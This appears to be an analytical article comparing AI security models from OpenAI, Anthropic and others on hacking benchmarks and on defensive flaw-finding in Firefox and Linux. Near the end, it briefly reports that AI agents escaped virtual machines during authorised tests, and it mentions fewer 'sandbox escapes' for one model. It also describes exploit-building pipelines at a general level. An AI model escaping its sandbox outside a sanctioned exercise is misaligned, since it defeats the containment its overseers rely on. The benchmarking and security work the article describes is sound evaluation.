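Fable's scores on hacking tests are a poor comparison for GPT-6 Cyber's because they can reflect Fable's safeguards rather than its hacking ability. In June, Anthropic published a chart of four attack tests for the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared an underlying model. According to VibeCodeHQ's description of the chart, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on a Firefox test, 83.8% on CyberGym, 38.7% on CyScenarioBench and 24.0% on OSS-Fuzz. Fable 5 scored zero on all four because its safeguards blocked the tasks.

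A Fable 5.2 score could also mislead because, in most of Anthropic's applications, the safeguards pass flagged security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hacking test of Fable 5.2 there might mostly measure Opus 4.8. The natural counterpart to Fable 5.2 is GPT-6 Astra with its ordinary safeguards on, and testing those two would show what the public can get from each company.

Google and the Japanese company Sakana AI also have security models, called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Fugu Cyber. The open-weight rivals include two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. It is unclear how these four would do on the tests GPT-6 Cyber has taken. Anthropic's table includes Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's general models, but has no scores for it on either security test.

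### How much is a 15-point gap on CyScenarioBench worth?

CyScenarioBench is private, so Irregular probably ran both models itself. If so, the two scores are more trustworthy than scores from a company's test of its own model, but the tasks may not have been equally hard.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. OpenAI's models faced ten scenarios in September. Suppose that Anthropic's models also faced ten, and that a model's success rates on different scenarios are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. If both sets of ten came at random from the same pool, the standard error of the gap between two models would be:

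√(29² / 10 + 29² / 10) ≈ 13 points

The 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's lead then runs from about −10 to +41 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 15 points about one time in four. If Irregular wrote one company's scenarios later, or made them harder on purpose, the uncertainty is even larger.

Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable because those models are more likely to have faced the same tasks. Mythos 5.2 was a clear improvement on Anthropic's earlier models. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off.

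GPT-6 Cyber's 61% is only two points above the 59% that Irregular reported in September for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber stronger than Astra on long tasks. If that finding is based on CyScenarioBench, the advantage may be small, though it could be larger if Irregular changed the scenarios and Astra did worse on the new ones.

Anthropic also led on this test in the summer. Mythos 5 scored 38.7% in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% in July. The lead in both rounds could mean either that Anthropic's models are better at long attacks or that Anthropic's scenarios were easier both times.

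The table's other security test, CVE Rediscovery, presumably measures whether a model can find publicly known flaws again for itself, since CVE numbers identify such flaws. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards 81.3%, and Mythos 5.1 78.3%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that Anthropic found the new model better at discovering vulnerabilities. The table has no OpenAI score for CVE Rediscovery, so these results can't be used to rank GPT-6 Cyber.

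### ExploitBench

ExploitBench would be a better basis for a comparison, because every model can be tested on the same flaws in the same harness. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the benchmark works and reports results for Anthropic's models.

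The model gets a version of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the fix that later removed it, and has up to 300 turns to build an attack. ExploitBench measures how far the model gets beyond showing that the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program, which is where many older tests stopped. It divides an attack into 16 abilities, grouped in five tiers. The lowest tier only requires the model to reach the faulty code. Higher tiers require it to gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox and then get out of the sandbox. At the top tier, it can run any code in the whole V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a tab.

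Software checks every ability, so no person or AI judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded. For the higher tiers, it repeats the attack with V8's memory arranged in different ways, so an attack that depends on one particular memory address fails.

In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it in the standard harness, although one did so twice with a private harness. Anthropic ran its own models and sent the records to the test's creators, who verified the results.

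The ExploitBench percentages that companies quote probably include credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview took full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, which would be 51%, but The Decoder gives its score as 69%. So the 78% that The Decoder reports for Mythos 5 doesn't mean that the model took full control in 78% of cases.

The Decoder's figure for Mythos Preview also differs from OpenAI's. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives the scores from a table that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6:

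| Model | ExploitBench score in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% |

Mythos Preview has two scores that are five points apart, possibly because they come from different variants of the test. In one variant, the harness adds prompts that encourage a model to use its remaining turns if it stops early, and tell it to finish when it is about to run out. That five-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table is weak evidence that Mythos 5 was better.

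### Did Astra's score fall from 100% to 39%?

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 22 points above Mythos 5. Some of OpenAI's large lead may be due to contamination, a concern the company itself has raised, because the model may have seen solutions during training. At least one of the flaws in the test dates from 2023 and has published attacks.

A high score doesn't have to come from memory, though. Mythos Preview built an attack on that 2023 flaw that worked nearly every time, while the publicly known attacks worked only sometimes. Lee knew of no public information about the technique it used. He had once discussed the idea privately with someone who had written an earlier attack, but they had dismissed it as too complicated.

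Astra reportedly scored 39% on a version of the test without the historical flaws, probably the one OpenAI built from 20 newer flaws, but this score is unconfirmed. Exploiting 7 of the 20 flaws in one run would give 35% and exploiting 8 would give 40%, so a score of 39%, if correct, must be an average over several runs or include credit for partial progress.

Either contamination or a harder test could explain a fall from 100% to 39%. The new test may be harder because OpenAI chose serious flaws and V8's developers keep adding defences. Running GPT-5.6 Sol or a Mythos model on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. If a model fell from about 75% on the old version to 30% on the new one, for instance, memorised answers would seem a much less likely explanation for Astra's fall.

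Astra's score on the new version can't be compared with a rival's score on the old one. Setting Astra's 39% on the new version against Mythos 5's 78% on the old one would make Anthropic look far ahead, even though Astra scored 100% on the old version. GPT-6 Cyber has no known score on either version.

Anthropic has dealt with contamination in a similar way. SCONE-bench, which it developed with partners, tests whether a model can steal money from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. For an update in May, Cheng and colleagues limited the test to 12 attacks reported after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million, roughly 75% more than the next model. But they tested only Anthropic's models, so the results don't show how OpenAI's compare.

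### Why CyberGym no longer separates the leading models

CyberGym, the forerunner of ExploitGym, measures an earlier stage of an attack. The model gets information about a known flaw and has to make an input that triggers it, but it doesn't have to use the flaw to run its own code.

Neowin reported these scores in June:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% |
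| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 25.95% |

GPT-5.5 Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by less than 4 points on CyberGym but by almost 14 on ExploitGym. Refusals may explain part of the difference, since a model is more likely to refuse a request for a working exploit than a request to trigger a known flaw. CyberGym also leaves little room for improvement, since a model that scores 82% can gain at most 18 points, and fewer if some of the remaining tasks are faulty or impossible.

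Epoch AI found that the first tests of this kind used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. The gap became visible after the release of ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

A CyberGym score for GPT-6 Cyber would therefore add little. A score of 88% would be higher than Mythos 5's score from June, but it could mean that GPT-6 Cyber is slightly better at reproducing flaws or that it is far better at exploiting them. CyberGym is still useful for weaker models, because a low score shows that a model struggles with a basic step.

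### The scores side by side

The table includes older Claude models where Mythos 5.2 has no known score. A dash marks an unknown.

| Test | Model | Score | Who ran it | Date (2026) | Safeguards | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Cyber | 31.3% | Irregular | November | – | – |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% | Irregular | November | – | – |
| FrontierCyber | Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
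| FrontierCyber | GLM-5.2 | 0% | Irregular | – | Self-hosted | – |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | Probably Irregular | November | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular | September | – | – |
| CyScenarioBench | Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | Probably Irregular | November | Reduced | – |
| CyScenarioBench | GLM-5.2 | 0% | Irregular | – | Self-hosted | – |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI | November | Reduced | Probably internal |
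| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI | November | Daybreak Blue | Probably internal |
| ExploitGym | Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Anthropic | May | – | Claude Code, 2 hours |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | – | – | – |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | OpenAI | September | – | Probably internal |
| ExploitBench | Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
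| ExploitBench | Mythos 5 | 78% | Anthropic | June | Reduced | – |
| CyberGym | GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | Mythos 5.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI | June | Reduced | – |
| CyberGym | Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Anthropic | June | Reduced | – |

CyScenarioBench is the only test on which both GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 have a score. Anthropic has probably also run Mythos 5.2 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, since its safety document for Mythos 5.1 covers both tests. According to that document, Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on each. But even if Anthropic has newer scores, they would be hard to compare with OpenAI's, because OpenAI appears to have used its own versions of the tests.

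The ExploitGym rows are the easiest to misread. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, nearly three times Mythos Preview's 17.5%, but Mythos Preview dates from April and was tested on the published version of ExploitGym, while GPT-6 Cyber was tested on OpenAI's version. If Mythos Preview's score rose on OpenAI's version in the same proportion as GPT-5.5's did, it would be about 34% (17.5 × 25.95 / 13.4). OpenAI also seems to have changed its version after June, so even that estimate may not be comparable with GPT-6 Cyber's score.

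The published ExploitGym gave every model the same prompts but ran each one in the harness its developer recommended, which for Claude models was Claude Code. This is a reasonable way to measure what customers can get from each product, but it is less useful for comparing the models themselves, since a better harness can make up for a weaker model.

### From GPT-6 Cyber to Mythos 5.2 through Astra

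Another way to compare the two models is to use GPT-6 Astra as a bridge. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra roughly level on FrontierCyber. Anthropic's table, in turn, compares Astra with Anthropic's newest model on programming and technical research:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 42.8% | 49.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) |
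| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 68.1% | 75.3% (Mythos 5.2) |

Fable 5.2 is a reasonable substitute for Mythos 5.2 here, because its safeguards rarely interfere with ordinary technical work. Anthropic reports scores for both models on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the scores differ by less than a point.

If GPT-6 Cyber is about as good at hacking as Astra, and hacking skill follows general technical skill, then Mythos 5.2 should be somewhat better at hacking than GPT-6 Cyber. This argument doesn't depend on CyScenarioBench, but several of its steps could be wrong.

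GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are roughly equal only on FrontierCyber. In OpenAI's own test on ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored six points higher than Astra. Some of that lead may come from Astra's refusals, but if most of it is real, GPT-6 Cyber's security training could have made up for a gap in general skill. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so we can't simply subtract one lead from the other.

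How far Astra trails Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is also uncertain. Anthropic chose the tests in its table, and although the choice of test makes little difference to which model comes out ahead, the size of the lead varies widely. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Astra 20.8%. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, the scores were 73.4% and 71.0%.

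The most doubtful assumption is that hacking skill follows general technical skill. Results from Anthropic's models give it some support. Fable 5.2 did best on FrontierCode, followed by Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.1. The order was the same on CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery, with Mythos 5.2 and 5.1 in place of the two Fables. But these are three models from one developer, probably trained in similar ways. OpenAI trains its Cyber models for particular security skills, so general technical skill is likely to predict hacking skill least well for them.

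The comparison through Astra thus adds a little support for Mythos 5.2, but it can't tell us the size of any lead.

An outside test could replace the weakest part of this argument. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models. If it ran Mythos 5.2 on Zero Energy with the model's safeguards off, it could directly compare Mythos 5.2 and Astra on hacking. Success rates might not show a difference, since Astra succeeded in every completed run, but time and cost could.

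### The case for OpenAI

The best argument that GPT-6 Cyber leads is that OpenAI's models have improved greatly since the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol was only 4.5 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Irregular and AISI both found a large jump from Sol to Astra, so OpenAI's choice of tests can't explain the improvement.

OpenAI then trained Astra further to make GPT-6 Cyber. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same harness. If Sol was nearly as good as Mythos 5, GPT-6 Cyber should be well ahead of Mythos 5, since it built more than five times as many exploits as Sol.

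The comparison with Sol exaggerates the gain in skill if Sol refused some of the work, as it did in OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests. More importantly, Anthropic has improved its models too. It has made two Mythos releases since Mythos 5, so GPT-6 Cyber has to beat Mythos 5.2. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's best score rose from 38.7% in June to 76.3% in November, while OpenAI's rose from 28% in July to 61%. Both companies roughly doubled their scores, so OpenAI's rapid progress is not evidence that it overtook Anthropic.

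OpenAI has a stronger case for its models at writing exploits than at running whole operations. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Cyber's result on ExploitGym both involve exploiting known flaws, which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do. A company that needs exploits for a long list of reported flaws has good reason to try GPT-6 Cyber, even if Mythos 5.2 is better at moving through a network.

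### The case for Anthropic

The evidence that Anthropic's models are ahead comes mostly from CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5.2 leads GPT-6 Cyber by 15 points and even Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, leads it by more than six. Differences in the tasks could account for both leads, but Anthropic also leads on general technical work and in the summer's ExploitBench table. OpenAI published that table itself, so bias toward Anthropic can't explain the result.

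Anthropic's broader claims deserve more caution. When it introduced Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". That same month, OpenAI reported a higher CyberGym score for GPT-5.5 Cyber. The lead was only 1.8 points, and CyberGym is a poor test for models this capable, but the result shows that either company can easily find a test on which its own model ranks first.

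Mythos 5.2 also has no known results on FrontierCyber or Zero Energy, which provide some of the outside evidence for OpenAI's models. A model could excel at completing CyScenarioBench's simulated operations and still be worse than GPT-6 Cyber at finding a new flaw in a fully updated phone.

Mythos 5.2 is probably better than GPT-6 Cyber at long operations, though the evidence is thin. There is no good reason yet to rank either model higher at writing exploits.

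### GLM-5.2 on Irregular's tests

The gap between GPT-6 Cyber and open-weight models is easier to establish because Irregular has run all three of its test sets on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters. Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself, so the developer's online filters could not have blocked the tests.

GLM-5.2 solved nothing on FrontierCyber or CyScenarioBench, while GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 challenges on FrontierCyber and scored 61% on CyScenarioBench. The two models probably faced different snapshots of FrontierCyber, so their scores on it aren't strictly comparable. But that is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 90 solved challenges, unless Irregular gave GLM-5.2 only a handful.

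The model solved three short tasks that needed several steps of exploitation, careful debugging and a new approach after the first one failed. In challenges it didn't complete, it sometimes ran its own code on the target, read memory it shouldn't have been able to read, or got into an internal network. On CyScenarioBench, it often finished scouting the network or the early part of an attack, but failed to carry the attack through to the end.

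Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 struggled more with sustained work than with technical skill. It rated the model's overall hacking ability about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 also stalled partway through AISI's range The Last Ones, which is consistent with Irregular's conclusion.

This weakness matters for the comparison because Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber strongest on long tasks. An attacker with GLM-5.2 might do nearly as well on a short, well-defined job as someone with a much better model, but small differences in reliability add up over many dependent steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time will get through 20 steps in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one that completes each step 80% of the time will do so about 1% of the time (0.80²⁰).

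An open-weight model could catch up quickly. If GLM-5.2 already has most of the techniques, better training for long tasks or a harness that keeps track of the plan could turn many of its partial attacks into complete ones. An attacker could add such a harness without waiting for a new model. GLM-5.3 has since come out, and Epoch AI found that it could build working attacks on Firefox, so we can't infer how it would do on FrontierCyber from GLM-5.2's zero.

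## How does GPT-6 Cyber compare with rival models in defence?

The available results don't show whether GPT-6 Cyber is better or worse than its rivals at defence. GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's models have both found many real flaws in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, but they searched different software versions and had different amounts of help. Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. The security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, which uses OpenAI's Cyber models to search open-source software for flaws. Developers have accepted fixes for 23% of the flaws reported, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

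### What a defensive score would measure

A model can be good at one part of defence and bad at another. Defenders have to find flaws before attackers do, decide which are dangerous, fix them without breaking anything else, and notice intruders who get in anyway.

Attack tests leave out measurements that defenders need. An attacker can ignore a model's false leads as long as one attack works, but a developer has to read every report, so a defensive score should count false reports. It should also count missed flaws, since an attacker may find them. A tester could check the model's severity ratings against the developers' own. A good fix should stop the original attack and variations on it, and the program should still pass its other tests.

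Irregular describes its three sets of tests as measures of offensive skill. FrontierCyber gives a model credit for finding and using a flaw, but none for fixing it. The results that OpenAI released with GPT-6 Cyber cover some of the defensive skills better than others:

| Skill | Reported results for GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, 1,724 flaws in Linux |
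| Judging severity | 30 known Firefox flaws shown to be worse than thought |
| Writing fixes | Proposed fixes for Firefox and Linux, but no success rate |
| Detecting intrusions | – |

InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports another test, in which GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra attacked web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 40.3% of the time and Astra 32%. Unlike ExploitGym, this test apparently requires a model to find the flaw itself, so the result suggests that OpenAI's extra training helped with more than writing exploits. However, Astra may have refused some tasks, and both scores come from OpenAI.

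### The Firefox campaign

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox, which OpenAI's staff reported to Mozilla along with the model's evidence, tests that reproduce the flaws, and proposed fixes. Engineers can run the tests to see the flaws occur, so they don't have to trust the model's explanation.

The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought, which is useful because developers tend to fix the most serious flaws first. But judging severity well also means not overrating minor flaws, and this result doesn't measure that. A model that rated every flaw as serious would catch all the underrated ones and waste a lot of developers' time. To rule that out, we would need to know how often GPT-6 Cyber rated a flaw higher than Mozilla did.

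Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI on 41 of 167 bugs, about a quarter, without naming a model. This confirms that OpenAI reported many real flaws, but not that GPT-6 Cyber found them, since OpenAI has other models and its own security researchers. An earlier advisory (Mozilla, 2026) credits an OpenAI researcher by name on two high-severity flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, also without mentioning a model.

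The difference between 41 and 81 isn't suspicious in itself, because Mozilla may have fixed the other flaws in different releases, and credits in advisories can greatly understate what a model found. HEAL Security reports that Mozilla attributed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's research team received separate credit for only three flaws.

Bot Mutiny cautions that every figure in OpenAI's announcement comes from OpenAI. The figure of 81 is still more trustworthy than a benchmark score that OpenAI calculated alone, because Mozilla assigned the severity ratings and could contradict a false claim about them.

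### The Linux run

The day before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI described a large search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Such a flaw doesn't get an attacker into the machine, but it can turn a minor break-in into a serious one. OpenAI attributes the work only to "our cyber model" in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, but credits GPT-6 Cyber in its launch results.

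Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how AI agents divided the work:

1. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth checking.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and marked suspicious logic.
3. Triage systems started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected flaw, to prove that it was real.
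4. Exploit agents tried to use the flaws against modern defences, such as KASLR, which hides where the kernel sits in memory, and SMEP, which stops the kernel from running code that belongs to ordinary programs.
5. The system drafted fixes for people to review.

The triage systems reproduced 1,724 of the flaws, meaning they triggered them on a running system. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 of these, which helps defenders set priorities by showing which flaws an attacker could definitely use. The other 776 may be harmless, or GPT-6 Cyber may have failed to find a way to exploit them.

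The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for the model. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at about $1,280 per exploited flaw. That is about $700 for each of the 1,724 flaws reproduced. These figures exclude the pay of the people who built the system and checked its results.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 exploits is better than most because both models used the same harness, but they may not have had the same budget. The models are also a generation apart, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-6 Cyber's security training and how much came from Astra, its underlying model.

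It isn't clear how many of the 948 flaws were new. In *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a third of the flaws "were being publicly discussed". If other people had already found that third, about 630 were new. But the phrase could refer to OpenAI's own reports, because kernel developers discuss many fixes on public mailing lists. OpenAI sent the developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, or 32% of the 948. If those were the flaws being discussed, all 948 could have been new.

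OpenAI's system generated patches for all 948 flaws, but a patch protects people only after the developers accept it and users install the update. Headlines that call the flaws "patched" are therefore also premature. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, are moving quickly.

GPT-6 Cyber has done other defensive work, sometimes alongside other OpenAI models. According to InternetUA, the models helped build and check exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library that Node.js and other software use. OpenAI also had agents attack its own infrastructure, where they combined several flaws to escape from small virtual machines. Trail of Bits ran a similar exercise with GPT-5.6 Cyber, which escaped from a virtual machine three times, the last time using three zero-days it had found itself.

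### What rivals' models have found

Firefox offers the closest comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because Mozilla rated the severity of both companies' findings.

| Reported (2026) | Model | New flaws | Rated high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | – | 81 |

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found its 22 flaws in two weeks, and that the 14 high-severity ones equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla therefore fixed somewhat more than 70 high-severity flaws that year. At that rate, GPT-6 Cyber's 81 are about a year's worth, and Mythos Preview's 180 are more than two years' worth.

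Mozilla itself announced the 271 flaws, according to the news story *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. The figure is better confirmed than OpenAI's 81 because the browser's maker attributed the flaws to a particular model. It also omits some of Mythos Preview's findings. HEAL Security mentions another 111 fixes from Mozilla's internal methods, about a third of which (roughly 37) were Mythos findings that went into other releases.

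Anthropic's largest vulnerability count comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Patch the Planet to Address Open-Source Vulnerabilities* says Glasswing had reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by June. That is about six times the number GPT-6 Cyber reproduced in Linux, but Glasswing's participants searched many programs, while OpenAI's Linux figures come from one run on one kernel.

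All of these results are for older Anthropic models. The main evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2 is its score on CVE Rediscovery, for which no OpenAI score is known. Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. If so, it would probably do very well on Firefox, though fewer easy flaws may be left there.

Google has separate systems for finding flaws and for fixing them. Its Big Sleep agent searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, and Google published a first batch of 20 in August 2025. Two months later, it introduced CodeMender, which writes fixes. Google said then that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one before submission. The accepted fixes are evidence of skill at repairing flaws, which a count of discovered flaws doesn't measure. But both figures are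 more than a year old and come from much weaker models than today's, so they are a poor guide to how Google compares now.

### Why the counts don't rank the models

The Firefox table doesn't establish that Mythos Preview is more than twice as good as GPT-6 Cyber at finding serious flaws, if only because Mythos Preview searched first. Few strong AI models had examined the browser at that point. By the time of GPT-6 Cyber's campaign, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, presumably including many of the easier ones, so finding 81 more could have been harder. On the other hand, Firefox's developers had added months of new code by then, which gave GPT-6 Cyber new places to look.

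The number of flaws a model finds also depends on the budget. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its Linux run, and spending twice as much might have turned up hundreds more flaws. We don't know what either company spent to reach its Firefox total, so we can't calculate flaws per dollar for either model.

Engineers can raise the number of findings by directing a model to the riskiest code, or lower it by throwing out weak reports. In Patch the Planet, security engineers review the findings first, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Software around the model can do some of the same work. Neowin describes a plugin for OpenAI's Codex that checks findings, sorts reports from other scanners and drafts patches.

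*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a recent pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings were kept. Some of the rest may have been real but duplicated or too minor to report. A company that published its raw findings could therefore look 20 times as productive as one that published only its checked reports.

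People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, gives the example of bugs that let a specially written input slow a program down. Whether such a bug is a security problem depends on how people use the program. On a public website, an attacker might be able to use it to take the service offline, but on someone's own computer it may only be a nuisance. Górny complains that such bugs can get absurdly high severity scores before the maintainers have given any input. Mozilla's ratings avoid this problem for Firefox, but the Glasswing total covers many projects, which may have used different rules.

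A fair comparison would give two models the same version of a program, the same budget and the same reviewers. It could also show roughly how many flaws both models had missed. Suppose one model found 180 flaws and the other found 80, with 40 on both lists. The second model would have found 22% of the first model's flaws (40 of 180). If it also found 22% of all the flaws in the program, there would be about 360 in total (180 × 80 / 40), including 140 that neither model had found. The true total would probably be higher, because both models would tend to find the same easy flaws. A security team deciding whether to pay for another search would learn more from this estimate than from either model's count.

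### How many flaws have been fixed?

Critics have pointed out that under 25% of the flaws on the Patch the Planet dashboard have been fixed. The figure is correct. Trail of Bits gives these numbers for 72 codebases:

| Status | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

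The share is low mainly because nobody has yet written patches for most of the unfixed flaws. Developers have accepted 472 of the 679 patches written so far, or 70%. The programme also keeps reporting new flaws, which lowers the share until someone fixes them. If it stopped searching, the share would rise even if developers fixed flaws no faster.

Trail of Bits' general response is that maintainers can't keep up now that anyone can use a leading AI model to file bug reports. It adds that sorting reports and writing patches take expertise, which its engineers provide. This explains the backlog, but the critics' point still stands. If AI models could already write reliable patches with little supervision, two-thirds of the flaws probably wouldn't still be waiting for a patch.

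The dashboard's figures don't show GPT-6 Cyber's own patch rate. Trail of Bits' page names GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Cyber, and the programme began more than four months before GPT-6 Cyber's release. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the programme's first week, engineers using GPT-5.5 Cyber and other models found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects. From these they produced 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and filed 51 issues. Dozens of engineers were assigned to the work, but they still found flaws faster than they proposed fixes.

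Patch rates also depend heavily on who receives the reports. Mozilla has paid engineers and fixed the 271 flaws from Mythos Preview in time for a single release, but a small open-source project may have only one volunteer. A model whose reports go mainly to companies like Mozilla would have a better patch rate than one whose reports go to neglected projects, even if the second model wrote better fixes.

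There is some evidence that the Cyber models' patches are good. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the findings were all correct, had realistic severity ratings, and came with working patches that needed only minor changes. The maintainer said other AI-generated reports usually identified a real bug but misjudged what the project was meant to protect against. Another maintainer received reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had undergone a security audit the year before. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to display, and some of the credit belongs to its engineers, who had checked and improved the work.

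Bad fixes can also do harm. Górny writes that maintainers have to check that each submitted fix works and doesn't cause new faults. Trail of Bits evidently sees the same risk, since it is releasing one tool that helps AI agents write patches and another that looks for anything the patches broke. An accepted patch is therefore only a rough sign of success. A stricter measure would count patches still in place some months later with no new flaw traced to them.

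### Tests of patching and detection

At least one public test has scored models from several companies on patching. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University built BountyBench from 40 flaws for which companies or projects had paid rewards. AI agents have to find a new flaw, or exploit or patch one they are given. An agent using OpenAI's o3 model patched 90% of the flaws it was given, but succeeded in only 12.5% of the tasks that involved finding one. Those results are too old to help rank today's models, and GPT-6 Cyber has no known score on the test. The patching tasks would probably be too easy to separate the current leaders, since the best score was already 90% in 2025.

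BountyBench's results are compatible with the backlog in Patch the Planet, where patches are the scarce part, because a patch in a benchmark only has to pass the tests. A maintainer also has to consider whether it fits the project's design, whether older versions need it, and whether it will cause trouble later.

The best evidence on how well GPT-6 Cyber judges severity comes from the previous generation. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said that specialised training had made GPT-5.6 Cyber better at judging how serious new zero-days were. GPT-6 Cyber may have the same improvement if OpenAI trained it in a similar way, and its work on the 30 underrated Firefox flaws is consistent with this.

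How well a model detects intrusions is harder to infer from any of these results. The model has to read records of logins, network traffic and running programs and pick out the few that don't belong, and it can be bad at this even if it is excellent at finding flaws in source code. Even a low rate of false alarms can make it useless. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A model that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be real.

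GPT-6 Cyber may not be the right OpenAI model to test for network defence, since OpenAI offers its general models for investigating break-ins through Daybreak Blue. A company choosing an AI model to watch its network would learn more from a comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, tested under the safeguards its own staff would face.
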